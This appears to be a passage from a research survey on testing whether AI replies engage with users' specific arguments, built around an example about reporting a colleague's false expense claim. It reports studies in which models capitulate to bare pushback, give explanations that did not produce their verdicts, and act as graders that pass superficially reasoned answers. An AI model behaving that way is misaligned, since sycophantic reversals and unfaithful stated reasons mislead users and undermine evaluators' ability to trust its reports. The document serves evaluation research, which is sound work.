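| Pair | *Nature* journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a reviewer of the same paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| GPT-4 and a reviewer of a different paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |
| Two human reviewers of the same paper | 28.58% | 35.25% |

After the swap, about 1% of the original overlap remained in the journals, compared with 10% at the conference. The conference papers all belong to one field, where reviewers tend to ask for similar things, so a swapped comment is more likely to fit. As with the uptake classifier, the comparison should therefore use closely related cases.

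The result rules out the crudest kind of generic feedback, but it is weaker evidence against stock points with details filled in. "Test this on more protein datasets" and "Test this on more traffic datasets" are the same request, yet a program that looks for strong matches may well count them as different. GPT-4 did tend to produce such points. Its feedback included requests for experiments on more datasets 2.2 times as often as human reviewers' feedback did, and comments on the implications of the research 7.3 times as often. When 308 researchers tried the system on their own papers, 64% found its feedback at least as specific as that of some human reviewers, but others complained that it was vague.

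A more basic limit is that feedback can be specific to a paper and still ignore an argument in it. Suppose the authors explain that they used one dataset because no other exists. A reviewer might name their method and field, then ask for more datasets without addressing the explanation. The shuffle would count this comment as specific because it fits no other paper. The listing reply to the employee would also pass, since a list about repaid money, a trip budget and a dismissal wouldn't make sense as an answer to a question about a rental contract.

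### Swapping between users who agree

A stricter test swaps replies between users who share a topic and a conclusion but argue differently. For example, a tester could pair the employee's message with one from a second employee, who mentions a new colleague, a tiny sum and a suspicious finance team. Both employees lean against reporting, so a reader can't tell from the topic or conclusion which employee a reply was meant for.

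The evaluator collects many such pairs of messages and gets a reply to each message. The evaluator deletes every sentence that only repeats the user's points, then shows a reader the rest of the reply and both messages. The reader picks the message the reply was written for, and would be right half the time by guessing.

Readers should do no better than chance at matching stock replies to the arguments that prompted them. The same should be true of replies that only list the user's points, once the evaluator removes those points. If the evaluator leaves them in, readers will match nearly every such reply correctly, and the test won't detect that it fails to answer the argument. Replies that do answer the arguments should be easy to match whether or not the repeated points are removed.

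The two users in a pair shouldn't share any arguments, because a good answer to a shared argument fits both users. Readers also have to judge separately whether each answer is adequate, because a bad answer can still be matched correctly. For example, a reply that mistakes the approved budget for an approved claim would be easy to match.

Real users who make different arguments also differ in other ways, such as the length and tone of their messages, and a model might react to those. To measure the effect of a single argument, the evaluator has to keep the rest of the message fixed.

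### Four edits to one message

Suppose the evaluator picks the employee's point about the budget and makes four versions of the message.

| Edit | What the new message contains | What should happen to the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the argument | No mention of the budget | The reason about the budget disappears |
| Replace it | "My colleague has never broken a rule before" | A reason about the colleague's record takes its place |
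| Paraphrase it | "Our boss signed off by email on what the trip could cost" | The reason stays the same, perhaps in new words |
| Add an irrelevant detail | "The trip was to Lisbon" | Nothing changes |

If the message no longer mentions a budget but the model still explains that a budget limit doesn't justify an invented expense, it is probably repeating a standard answer to questions about expense claims. If the model cites Lisbon, an irrelevant detail, as a reason, it is treating everything in the message as relevant.

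The replacement and the paraphrase can be combined into one score:

score = share of replies whose reason changed after replacement − share whose reason changed after paraphrase

The subtraction is necessary because a model's reasons can vary even when the user's argument hasn't been edited. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, warns that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input. A difference between one run before an edit and one run after it is therefore very weak evidence that the edit had an effect. Replies to a paraphrase include this random variation, plus any effect of the wording alone.

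Testing one paraphrase may not be enough. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment with five wordings of each kind of pushback. An effect seen in a small Llama model with a single wording did not hold across all five.

In the invented example below, the evaluator writes 50 messages about expense claims and edits one argument in each. A reader sees the replies to the original and edited messages without knowing which edit the evaluator made, and marks whether the reason given on the edited point differs in substance.

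| Kind of reply | Changed after replacement | Changed after paraphrase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.02 |
| Erratic (new reasons on every run) | 40 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 0.12 |
| Listing, if repeated points count as reasons | 48 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0.88 |
| Listing, with repeated points crossed out | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0.02 |
| Answering | 44 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.76 |

Without the subtraction, the erratic model would look almost as responsive as the one that answers arguments, with 40 changes against 44. After the subtraction it scores 0.12, but the margin of error with only 50 messages is about 0.17, so its true score could be zero. The listing replies get the best score in the table if the evaluator leaves the restatements in, and one of the worst if the evaluator removes them first.

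The score counts any change of reason, even a change for the worse. It would count a remark about loyalty made in response to the point about the colleague's clean record, so someone still has to check whether the new reason answers the new argument.

Good edits are hard to write. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe several problems with earlier experiments. Inserting random words produces text that nobody would write. When they applied an existing method for changing one feature at a time to the records of breast cancer patients, it produced cases that made no medical sense. Changing a single feature also misses how features combine, and the employee's arguments combine too. Dismissal looks excessive partly because the colleague repaid the money so quickly, so deleting the repayment should also change the answer to the point about dismissal.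 The evaluator needs to write down the expected changes before seeing any replies.

### Adding details that don't matter

Most published evidence on such edits concerns irrelevant details. Two studies by overlapping teams at the Australian National University reached rather different conclusions about their effect.

In the first of two experiments in the 2025 study, Kilov and colleagues had six models and a group of lay people respond to 12 moral dilemmas from published datasets. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs and chose the one that better identified the morally relevant features. They preferred four of the models to the lay people, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people. GPT-4o did best, and the researchers estimated that it would win about 58% of its comparisons with a lay response.

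For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of everyday stories. They took out morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, winning an estimated 41% of comparisons. But none of the models differed significantly from lay people at attaching reasons to the facts they had identified, so they seem to have had trouble noticing the relevant facts rather than explaining why they mattered.

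The drop is real but modest, and the irrelevant details may not explain all of it. The second experiment also used neutral language, new raters, and different, unpublished cases, so models could no longer benefit from having seen them in training. A true edit test would have added the details to the original 12 cases and changed nothing else. The researchers had also picked the best human response to each case, which made the comparison harder for the models.

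The later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), does add noise to fixed cases. It introduces MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases written by GPT-5.4. The researchers added irrelevant details to each case, or put an unrelated chat history or a short happy, sad or neutral story before it. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions.

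The researchers used software to score how close the lists were in meaning, as Lai did with claims in debates, rather than asking people or another model to grade them. The maximum is again 1. They matched each feature in one list to the closest feature in the other, then averaged the scores for these matches. For a baseline, they compared lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases, which averaged 0.61. The clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers concluded that it left their content largely intact.

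The newer models are more capable, which probably explains part of the difference from 2025. The 1,000 cases are also easier in one respect, because the researchers favoured those whose vocabulary most clearly signalled a moral theme, whereas in 2025 they had removed such words. A model can more easily spot "betrayed" or "cruel" among irrelevant details than notice that a neutrally described event matters.

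In the 2025 study, people judged whether a model had found the right features. MORPH-1K instead measures whether a model lists the same features twice, so it doesn't penalize a model that misses the same fact both times.

Like swapping feedback between distant papers, comparing against unrelated cases sets a low bar. Suppose a model lists six features in the clean case. In the noisy case it finds five of them again, at a similarity of 0.86, but misses the sixth, whose closest match scores 0.61, no better than a match from an unrelated case. The average is still 0.82, within the range the eight models achieved, so the score would barely reflect the loss even if the missing feature was the colleague's likely dismissal. As a check, Kilov and colleagues ran a very small model, which scored near 0.61 in several conditions. This shows that the measure can detect a collapse, but it doesn't establish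 whether the measure can detect the loss of a single consideration.

They also admit that a model producing "generic, template-like content" would get a perfect score. The stock reply to the employee stays the same when someone adds Lisbon to the message or paraphrases it. Stability under irrelevant edits is a good sign only if the same model's reasons change when someone replaces an argument.

### Changing the verdict because the user argued

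So far the edits have tested only the reasons. A change in the verdict too would not show that the model considered the argument's merits, because it may only have yielded to the user.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a rebuttal from another model that had chosen differently. The rebuttals varied in how much of the other model's reasoning they contained. In a further version, the user just asserted the other answer ("The answer should be C"). The table shows how often the models switched to the answer in the rebuttal.

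| Rebuttal | All cases | Model was right at first | Model was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other answer only, in formal wording | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| About half of the reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| All of the reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Casual assertion | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

When the model's first answer was right, the rebuttal argued for a wrong answer, so any reasoning in it had to contain a mistake. Adding the full reasoning still raised the switching rate from 16.4% to 45.2%, a rise of 29 percentage points, compared with 35 points when the first answer was wrong. Most of the effect of the extra reasoning therefore did not depend on whether the model was right at first.

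The quality of the reasoning still mattered somewhat. In a sample of 319 cases, a separate model graded both sides' reasoning, and the rebuttals that succeeded tended to be better than those that failed. Kim and Khashabi also took the switches away from wrong answers and subtracted the switches away from right ones, much as the edit score subtracts changes after a paraphrase. The difference was 21.1 points with full reasoning and 15.2 with the answer alone.

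The high rate for casual assertion calls for some caution, because some models may have been obeying the user. The formal rebuttals included a request to weigh the new material against the model's own earlier analysis. "The answer should be C" contains no such request and reads almost like an instruction.

The researchers also showed each model its own answer and the competing one side by side and asked it to pick the better one. On average, the eight models abandoned a right answer in about 31% of these comparisons, compared with 45.2% when a user presented the same full reasoning as a rebuttal. Since the arguments were the same, the difference came from how they were presented.

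Kim and Khashabi also noticed in the conversation logs that the models seldom apologised when they switched. They dropped their earlier reasoning or altered it to fit the user's answer. This makes capitulation difficult to spot in a reply to the employee. "Your colleague could lose a job over money repaid within hours, so reporting would be out of proportion" reads like a considered change of mind, but the model might have produced an equally neat justification for giving way to any other objection.

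More recent experiments suggest that models still capitulate. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers after a plain "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% after a false counter-claim. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the user's disagreement from the answer the user puts forward, and finds that for short factual questions the named answer accounts for almost all of the effect. Evaluators of advice should therefore test "I don't agree" and "I think I should say nothing" separately.

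A model that never changes its position isn't necessarily better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when a user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, while the figures for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. The reliable-source cases included some where changing the answer was warranted, so Opus 5 resisted good evidence nearly as much as it resisted the user.

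An evaluator can distinguish stubbornness from giving in to pressure by making each lead to a different answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) includes a condition in which the model's first answer, the answer the user insists on and the answer supported by new information all differ. A model that keeps its first answer is being stubborn, and one that adopts the user's is giving in to pressure. The same test could be applied to the expense claim. Suppose the model has advised the employee to report the colleague. The employee insists on saying nothing, but adds that the company is letting staff correct false claims this month without penalty. The new fact supports a third option, urging the colleague to correct the claim.

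Graders also need a rule for telling capitulation from persuasion. *FIGS* (2026) tells its model grader to look for a reversal towards the user "after pressure without new reasons". By that rule, a model that changes its advice after the user first mentions the dismissal hasn't necessarily capitulated. The rule is less helpful when the user gives a new but bad reason, and Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that such reasons sway models quite often. So the evaluator should also try an argument that is as long as the sound one but plainly flawed, for instance that the claim must have been accurate because the company fired the last person reported. If the flawed argument changes the verdict as often as the sound one, the model is responding to the presence of an argument rather than its merit.

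### Debates between models

When models debate each other, researchers can control exactly which arguments each model receives. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o separately answered difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: after being asked only to reconsider, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

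| What the model saw before answering again | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 37.0% |
| The other answers | 46.9% |
| The other answers and their reasoning | 50.6% |

With no argument at all, 37% of the answers changed. An evaluator who saw only the last condition might conclude that the arguments changed half of the answers, but the reasoning added less than four percentage points to the effect of the bare answers. The 37% comes from questions on which the copies had already disagreed, so it overstates how unstable GPT-4o is in general. The rate also ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark, so an evaluator has to measure it for each model.

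Hao and colleagues then picked out 487 cases in which a copy kept its answer until it saw the reasoning. These cases come closest to a verdict that changed because of an argument. The copy moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 146 cases, from a right answer to a wrong one in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. So even when reasoning changes a verdict, the change isn't evidence that the reasoning was good.

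In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied debates about logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Each puzzle has one solution, so the researchers could see whether a model yielded to a good argument or to the majority. Debate improved accuracy overall, but a model that began in a majority with the wrong answer usually failed to correct itself. The best model did so in 34.4% of such cases and the worst in 3.6%.

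They also found that models which followed well-reasoned contributions reached the right answer over 90% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model grader decided which contributions were well reasoned, and in a logic puzzle those will mostly be the correct ones.

The opposite pattern appears on opinion questions, which have no correct answer to converge on. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Before each turn, a model received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position, or no instruction about tone. The models reported strong agreement with the other side in 71% to 96% of their replies under friendly instructions, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. A separate model read the replies and mostly confirmed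 these self-reports, so the text of the replies had changed too.

The models rarely changed their own positions. Qian found that a model's first and last answers chose the same option in over 92% of cases. In a follow-up, Qian secretly told one model to oppose whatever the other had just said. The other model became far more argumentative, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in normal debates.

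Keeping a position isn't a mistake on a matter of opinion. But it matters to an evaluator that the replies took up particular arguments, conceding some and disputing others, while the answers didn't change. The employee could get the same kind of replies from a model that advises reporting every time.

Qian also compared the effect of an argument with that of filler, a neutral sentence repeated until it was about as long as the argument. Two of the models then rated their own earlier statement on a seven-point scale. When both sides had been disagreeing, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave an average rating of 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after a real argument. The other model, Inkling, moved only from 6.97 to 6.84. So an argument can weaken a model's support for its stated reasons without changing its choice. The comparison with filler shows that the extra text alone didn't cause the drop. The same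 control would suit an edit test, because deleting an argument also shortens the message.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

If a verdict stays the same while the reasons adapt to each user, the reasons may have had no part in producing it. Researchers can't directly observe whether they did, but they can test it by treating an explanation as a prediction. If a model's stated reason for advising a user to report is that the accounts contain a false entry, that explanation should help a reader guess what the model would advise if the accounts were correct.

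Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The measure is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A negative value means the explanations misled the predictor.

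One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, removing between 11% and 37% of their errors. This is good evidence that stated reasons carry information about a model's behavior. The explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide that an outsider lacks.

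Most of the errors remained, however, and 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers at stake, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although following its stated principle would have meant staying on course both times.

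That explanation would do well in a test of whether reasons answer arguments, because it is relevant, mentions the equal numbers, and gives a reason for the choice. Only the edit revealed the problem. A single pair of runs can mislead, as *From Plausible to Actionable* warns, but Mayne and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Their questions all had two possible answers, whereas advice is open-ended. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to free text. They split each of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points, wrote new inputs to which those points should apply, and checked how many appeared in the new outputs. The share was 81% to 89% for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The medical figures are less reliable because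 GPT-4 Turbo often split the explanations wrongly and many of the new inputs didn't fit the points. But medical advice is much closer than news summaries to what the employee is asking for, and the explanations for it predicted the model's new outputs poorly.

An evaluator can test the expense claim the same way, by replacing the user's argument with ones that should change the advice. Suppose the employee now writes that the colleague has told the finance team about the false entry and that the team has corrected it. The model's stated reason, concern for accurate accounts, then no longer supports reporting. If the model still recommends reporting, that concern probably didn't produce the verdict, however well it answered the point about the budget. If the advice changes, the evaluator needs to repeat the test with bare pushback and with a flawed argument of the same length, because a model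 that gives in to any pushback would also change its advice.

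## Grading replies with rubrics and follow-up questions

Swap tests and edit tests need many messages and repeated runs of the model. To judge a single reply, an evaluator can have a grader, either a person or another language model, read it alongside the user's message and score how it addresses each argument. Model graders are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes.

### One row for each argument

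The grader lists the user's arguments before looking at the reply, so that a fluent reply can't influence the list. For each argument, the grader then answers four questions:

1. Does the reply identify the argument?
2. Does it state the argument fairly?
3. Does it offer a reason that bears on the argument?
4. Does it make clear what effect the argument has on the verdict?

The third question applies Govier's relevance criterion to the user's argument as well as the verdict, so a general remark about honesty gets no credit. The fourth question is separate because a reply can comment sensibly on an argument and still leave the user unsure what follows from it. For example, "Losing a job over money repaid within hours would be harsh" addresses the dismissal but doesn't tell the employee whether that is a reason to stay silent. An argument may change the verdict, leave it unchanged, or change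 how the user should carry it out.

| Reply | Argument | Identified | Stated fairly | Reason that bears on it | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | All three | no | – | no | no |
| Listing | All three | yes | yes | no | no |
| Answering | Repayment | yes | yes | yes | yes (report, but a mild penalty is enough) |
| Answering | Approved budget | yes | yes | yes | only implied (none) |
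| Answering | Dismissal | yes | yes | yes | yes (changes how to report) |

Adding up the "yes" answers would be misleading, because the listing reply would get six out of twelve without answering any of the arguments. Counting the arguments with a "yes" to the third question is more useful. This gives zero for the stock and listing replies and three for the answering reply.

The sheet doesn't measure whether the reasons are good enough. For example, giving the colleague a chance to come forward may not prevent a dismissal, and the answering reply doesn't explain why the employee should accept that risk. As in Daly's second step, judging whether a reason is adequate may require an expert, here someone who knows how companies treat expense fraud.

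The sheet also catches two failures that most of the automatic measures would miss. The reply that misstates the approved budget as an approved claim gets a "no" for fairness. The reply that gives way as soon as the employee mentions the dismissal gets a "no" for the third question because it doesn't explain why the dismissal outweighs everything else, which is a warning sign of capitulation.

In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar sheet on a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected laboratory findings. One model proposes an explanation, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. A model grader split the criticisms into 332 separate demands and judged that the first model had conceded 61% of them, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and dropped 3%.

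A proposer that gave way to every criticism would drop none of them, so dropping only 3% doesn't show that the replies were good. The label "conceded" doesn't record whether there was a good reason to concede. Byun and colleagues also point out that the labels don't show how much the criticism changed the final explanations. When they reran the system, adding one round of criticism changed the explanations far more than random variation would. Going from one round to five added almost nothing, though by then the explanations varied so much between identical runs that a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

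### Scores out of ten, five and forty

Most published schemes for debates give a reply one or more overall marks. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), models debate each other, and a model grader scores their replies for "Rebuttal Precision" on a scale from 1 to 10. To score well, a reply must address a specific argument, locate the exact error in it, explain why it is wrong and show what difference the error makes. Generic agreement, generic disagreement and summaries score low.

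These requirements are close to the four questions on the sheet, but a single mark doesn't show which of them a reply failed. It also assumes that the argument contains an error. The employee's point about the dismissal doesn't, so a good reply accepts it and adjusts the advice. A second mark in the same scheme handles this better because it covers replies that change position as well as those that hold firm. A model that changes its mind has to identify the mistake it is correcting, and one that doesn't has to rebut the specific criticism.

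*Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers answer peer reviewers. Its grader scores nine components from 0 to 5, grouped into relevance, argument and communication. Under relevance, a reply earns marks for covering every major point, interpreting the criticism correctly and offering concrete actions instead of generic assurances. Under argument, it loses marks for superficial restatement. The criteria are sensible, but a courteous, well-organised reply can make up under communication some of the marks it loses elsewhere.

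The problem is worse with more categories. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored each debater from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, including counterargument handling, specificity, clarity, logical structure and evidence. A debater who ignored the other side completely could still get 35 out of 40.

They used these totals to choose the winning answer to multiple-choice questions. This worked best for small models. Three copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, for example, reached 67.2% on a test of general academic knowledge, their highest score with any method compared. But the benefit depended on the models and the number of debaters. GPT-5-mini is also much stronger than Phi-4-mini, so it may have recognised the right answer and scored the argument for it generously. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that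 a grader can tell which debater engaged with the other side.

### What philosophers put in their rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. The largest collection for moral reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), which Zhu and Lazar later revisited. For it, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each. One dilemma is whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a sign of affection. In others, an AI system is in charge, for example of scarce medicine for sick children.

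Each criterion has a weight from 1 (slightly important) to 3 (critically important), or from −1 to −3 if it describes a fault. An answer earns the weight of every good criterion it meets and every fault it avoids:

score = 100 × (weight of good criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

where the weights of faults count as positive numbers. Suppose a rubric has two good criteria, with weights of 3 and 2, and one fault with a weight of −3. An answer that meets only the first criterion and avoids the fault scores 100 × (3 + 3)/8 = 75. A blank page also avoids the fault, so it would score 37.5. Faults are much rarer in the real rubrics, and with their overall mix of weights a blank page would get about 10.

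The creators tested whether the rubrics favoured a particular verdict. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good answers arguing for one option, and another group did the same for the other option. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which were not significantly different. Experts also wrote deliberately weaker answers, and these scored lower than the good ones. A rubric can therefore score the reasons in an answer without favouring its conclusion, and an evaluator of generic justifications needs to do the same.

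Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so the creators also report a second score, in which they multiply a model's average by 1,000 and divide by the average length of its answers in characters. This penalises length so heavily that a model scoring 30 with 500-character answers ends up with 60, ahead of one scoring 55 with 1,000-character answers. Answering three arguments takes more space than ignoring them, so this correction would often favour stock replies.

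### How general should a criterion be?

When the leading models that Zhu and Lazar tested wrote their own rubrics, they captured more than four fifths of the content in the philosophers' rubrics. Length can't be the main explanation. GPT-5.4 had more chances of a match because it wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with the philosophers' 23, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many as the philosophers and captured nearly as much as GPT-5.4.

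The same models did worse when they answered the dilemmas, and Zhu and Lazar tested whether the wording of the philosophers' criteria was part of the reason. They found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model-written one made much the same point, then checked the same answers against both. The answers met the model-written version 89.4% of the time and the human version 81.4%. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The human criterion required an honest assessment of whether a small room was both suitable and humane for a large, active dog, and a model's answer failed it. The same answer passed the model-written criterion, which only required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit the dog.

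The benchmark's instructions required the philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

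| Criteria | Three leading models, before and after | Two small models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | 58.5 → 96.3 | 54.1 → 94.4 |
| Left alone | 87.0 → 86.8 | 84.9 → 85.0 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original wording had hidden the models' ability. They are right that it is unfair to fail a good answer for omitting one of many possible remarks. But a criterion no longer helps tell models apart once nearly all of them meet it, and we can't tell from the rise in scores how much comes from fairer wording and how much from lower standards.

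One rewritten criterion comes from a dilemma about whether to take medication a therapist has recommended. The original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new one only requires it to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options and future care. A stock sentence about how declining treatment can limit your options would probably satisfy it.

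A rubric that is fair to every good answer to a dilemma can't show whether a reply answered a particular user's argument. Suppose the rubric for the expense claim contains the criterion "Explains that a spending limit does not permit an invented expense". Under the generality rule, someone might change it to "Considers the manager's role". The listing reply would then pass because it mentions that the manager approved the budget.

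The conflict arises because the philosophers wrote criteria for a dilemma, which people can approach in many ways. Once a user has offered an argument as a reason, every good reply has to address it. The criterion can then name the argument without requiring a particular answer: "Gives a reason why the approved budget does or does not excuse the claim". A reply passes whether it explains that a budget is only a limit or argues that the manager's approval does excuse the colleague, but the listing reply fails.

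Someone has to write new criteria of this kind for each message, which takes time and makes scores harder to compare between users. Models are good at listing considerations, so they could draft the criteria, but people would need to check the drafts. When three leading models judged whether the same criteria were general enough, all three agreed on only 69.8% of them. Each model passed between 52% and 70% of the philosophers' criteria, so the share that counts as too narrow depends a good deal on which model is checking.

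### Questioning a model about its own argument

A grader who only reads a finished reply can't tell whether the model has anything to say beyond it. Henselmans and colleagues therefore ask the model follow-up questions. Their protocol has four phases:

1. The model reads a moral dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers keep both the reasoning it wrote before the verdict and the justification it presented to the reader, and run the remaining phases separately on each.
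2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main type of argument in the text, usually from a list of thirteen of Walton's schemes. It then rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the people and stakes in the dilemma.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. Two model graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each answer on Govier's three criteria, then score the defence as a whole.

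If a model advised the employee to report because honesty matters at work, the second phase would probably classify this as an argument from values. A critical question might then be whether honesty conflicts with another value in this case, such as proportionate punishment. A model that only repeated a familiar phrase might answer it poorly.

The researchers tested nine models on 200 dilemmas, chosen because neither option was clearly right. Excluding GPT-5.4's encrypted reasoning and a few unusable results left 6,778 scored cells, each holding one grader's scores for one defence. A cell counted as a failure if the grader found that, on at least one point, the defence did not meet a criterion at all. The two graders agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and a person resolved the disagreements.

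That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because only 18.2% of defences failed, and two graders who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. The graders disagreed on about 30% of the defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, but on less than 5% of those by each of the other models.

The same two models failed most often, at 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.6% for Llama 3.3. The other seven ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. Llama often didn't follow the required format, so its failure rate partly reflects formatting errors. Claude graded its own defences, which might have distorted its result, but when GPT-5.4 graded them, it failed them about as often for not adequately addressing the questions.

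Fewer than 0.5% of each model's defences failed on relevance, and most failures were for insufficient reasons. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds (738 and 767 words), but used words like "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often. The models usually lost marks for qualifying a claim under questioning, and seldom for contradicting themselves.

Qualifying a claim can be the right response. The employee might ask what to do if the company was certain to fire the colleague, and a sensible adviser might say that this would weaken the case for reporting. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't separate a justified qualification from an evasive one. The fourth question on the score sheet helps a little, because an evasive reply tends to leave the effect on the verdict unclear.

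### When the published argument differs from the reasoning

The researchers also used the protocol to compare the type of argument in a model's reasoning with the type in its justification. The types differed in at least 20% of dilemmas for each of the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could read, and in 42% for Llama 3.3. Arguments that weigh actions against values were the most common type in both texts. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications.

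Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models shift to appeals to consequences because these are easier to defend in a short text. An evaluator who reads only the justifications would then overestimate how much the models relied on consequences. However, only one grader classified each argument, so some of the mismatches may be due to inconsistent labelling. Random errors wouldn't easily explain why appeals to consequences doubled, but the 20% figure could still be too high. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the graders also saw only a summary of the reasoning.

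A mismatch doesn't prove that a justification is unfaithful. A model may weigh several arguments before its verdict and then present a different one as the most important. Even if the texts match, the argument may not have produced the verdict, because the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

### Taking the questions from the user's argument

The protocol has a more basic limitation for detecting generic justifications. Its dilemmas contain no arguments from a user, and its critical questions are based on the arguments in the model's own reply. If the model gave the stock reply, the questions would be about whether everyone should follow the same rules. The model could answer them all well without discussing the repaid money, the budget or the dismissal.

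An evaluator can fix this by applying the second phase to the user's message, so that the critical questions come from the employee's own points.

Follow-up questions can prompt an answer that the original reply lacked. When asked whether approving a budget permits an invented expense, most current models will explain that it doesn't. The evaluator should therefore grade the first reply before asking anything, then grade the follow-up answers separately. If the first reply fails and the follow-up passes, the model could have answered the argument but didn't, which points to a problem with how it writes replies. If both fail, that suggests the model has no good answer.

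### How far to trust a model grader

People don't always agree about whether a reply meets a criterion. For *MoReBench*, two experts graded each of 300 replies, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *MoReBench* then compared twelve model graders with the experts using F1, a score that falls when a grader misses criteria that a reply met or credits ones it didn't. All twelve scored between 73 and 78 out of 100. Paying more for a grader improved the score very little. The cheapest, at 86 cents for the whole test, slightly outscored one that cost 259 dollars.

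Those criteria were narrow and called for a yes or no. Model graders can do much worse with broad criteria that require expert knowledge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The written part requires candidates to draft a judgment in an invented case, and the pass mark is 50 out of 100. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o marked them separately, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and a correct analysis of the case for comparison.

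| Model | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o gave passing grades to three judgments that the committee failed, and it scored the best and worst judgments almost the same. The largest gap was in the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every model 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each of them 28. Style and language counted for only ten points, so good prose alone doesn't explain the high scores. GPT-4o also gave high marks for legal reasoning to texts that only looked well reasoned.

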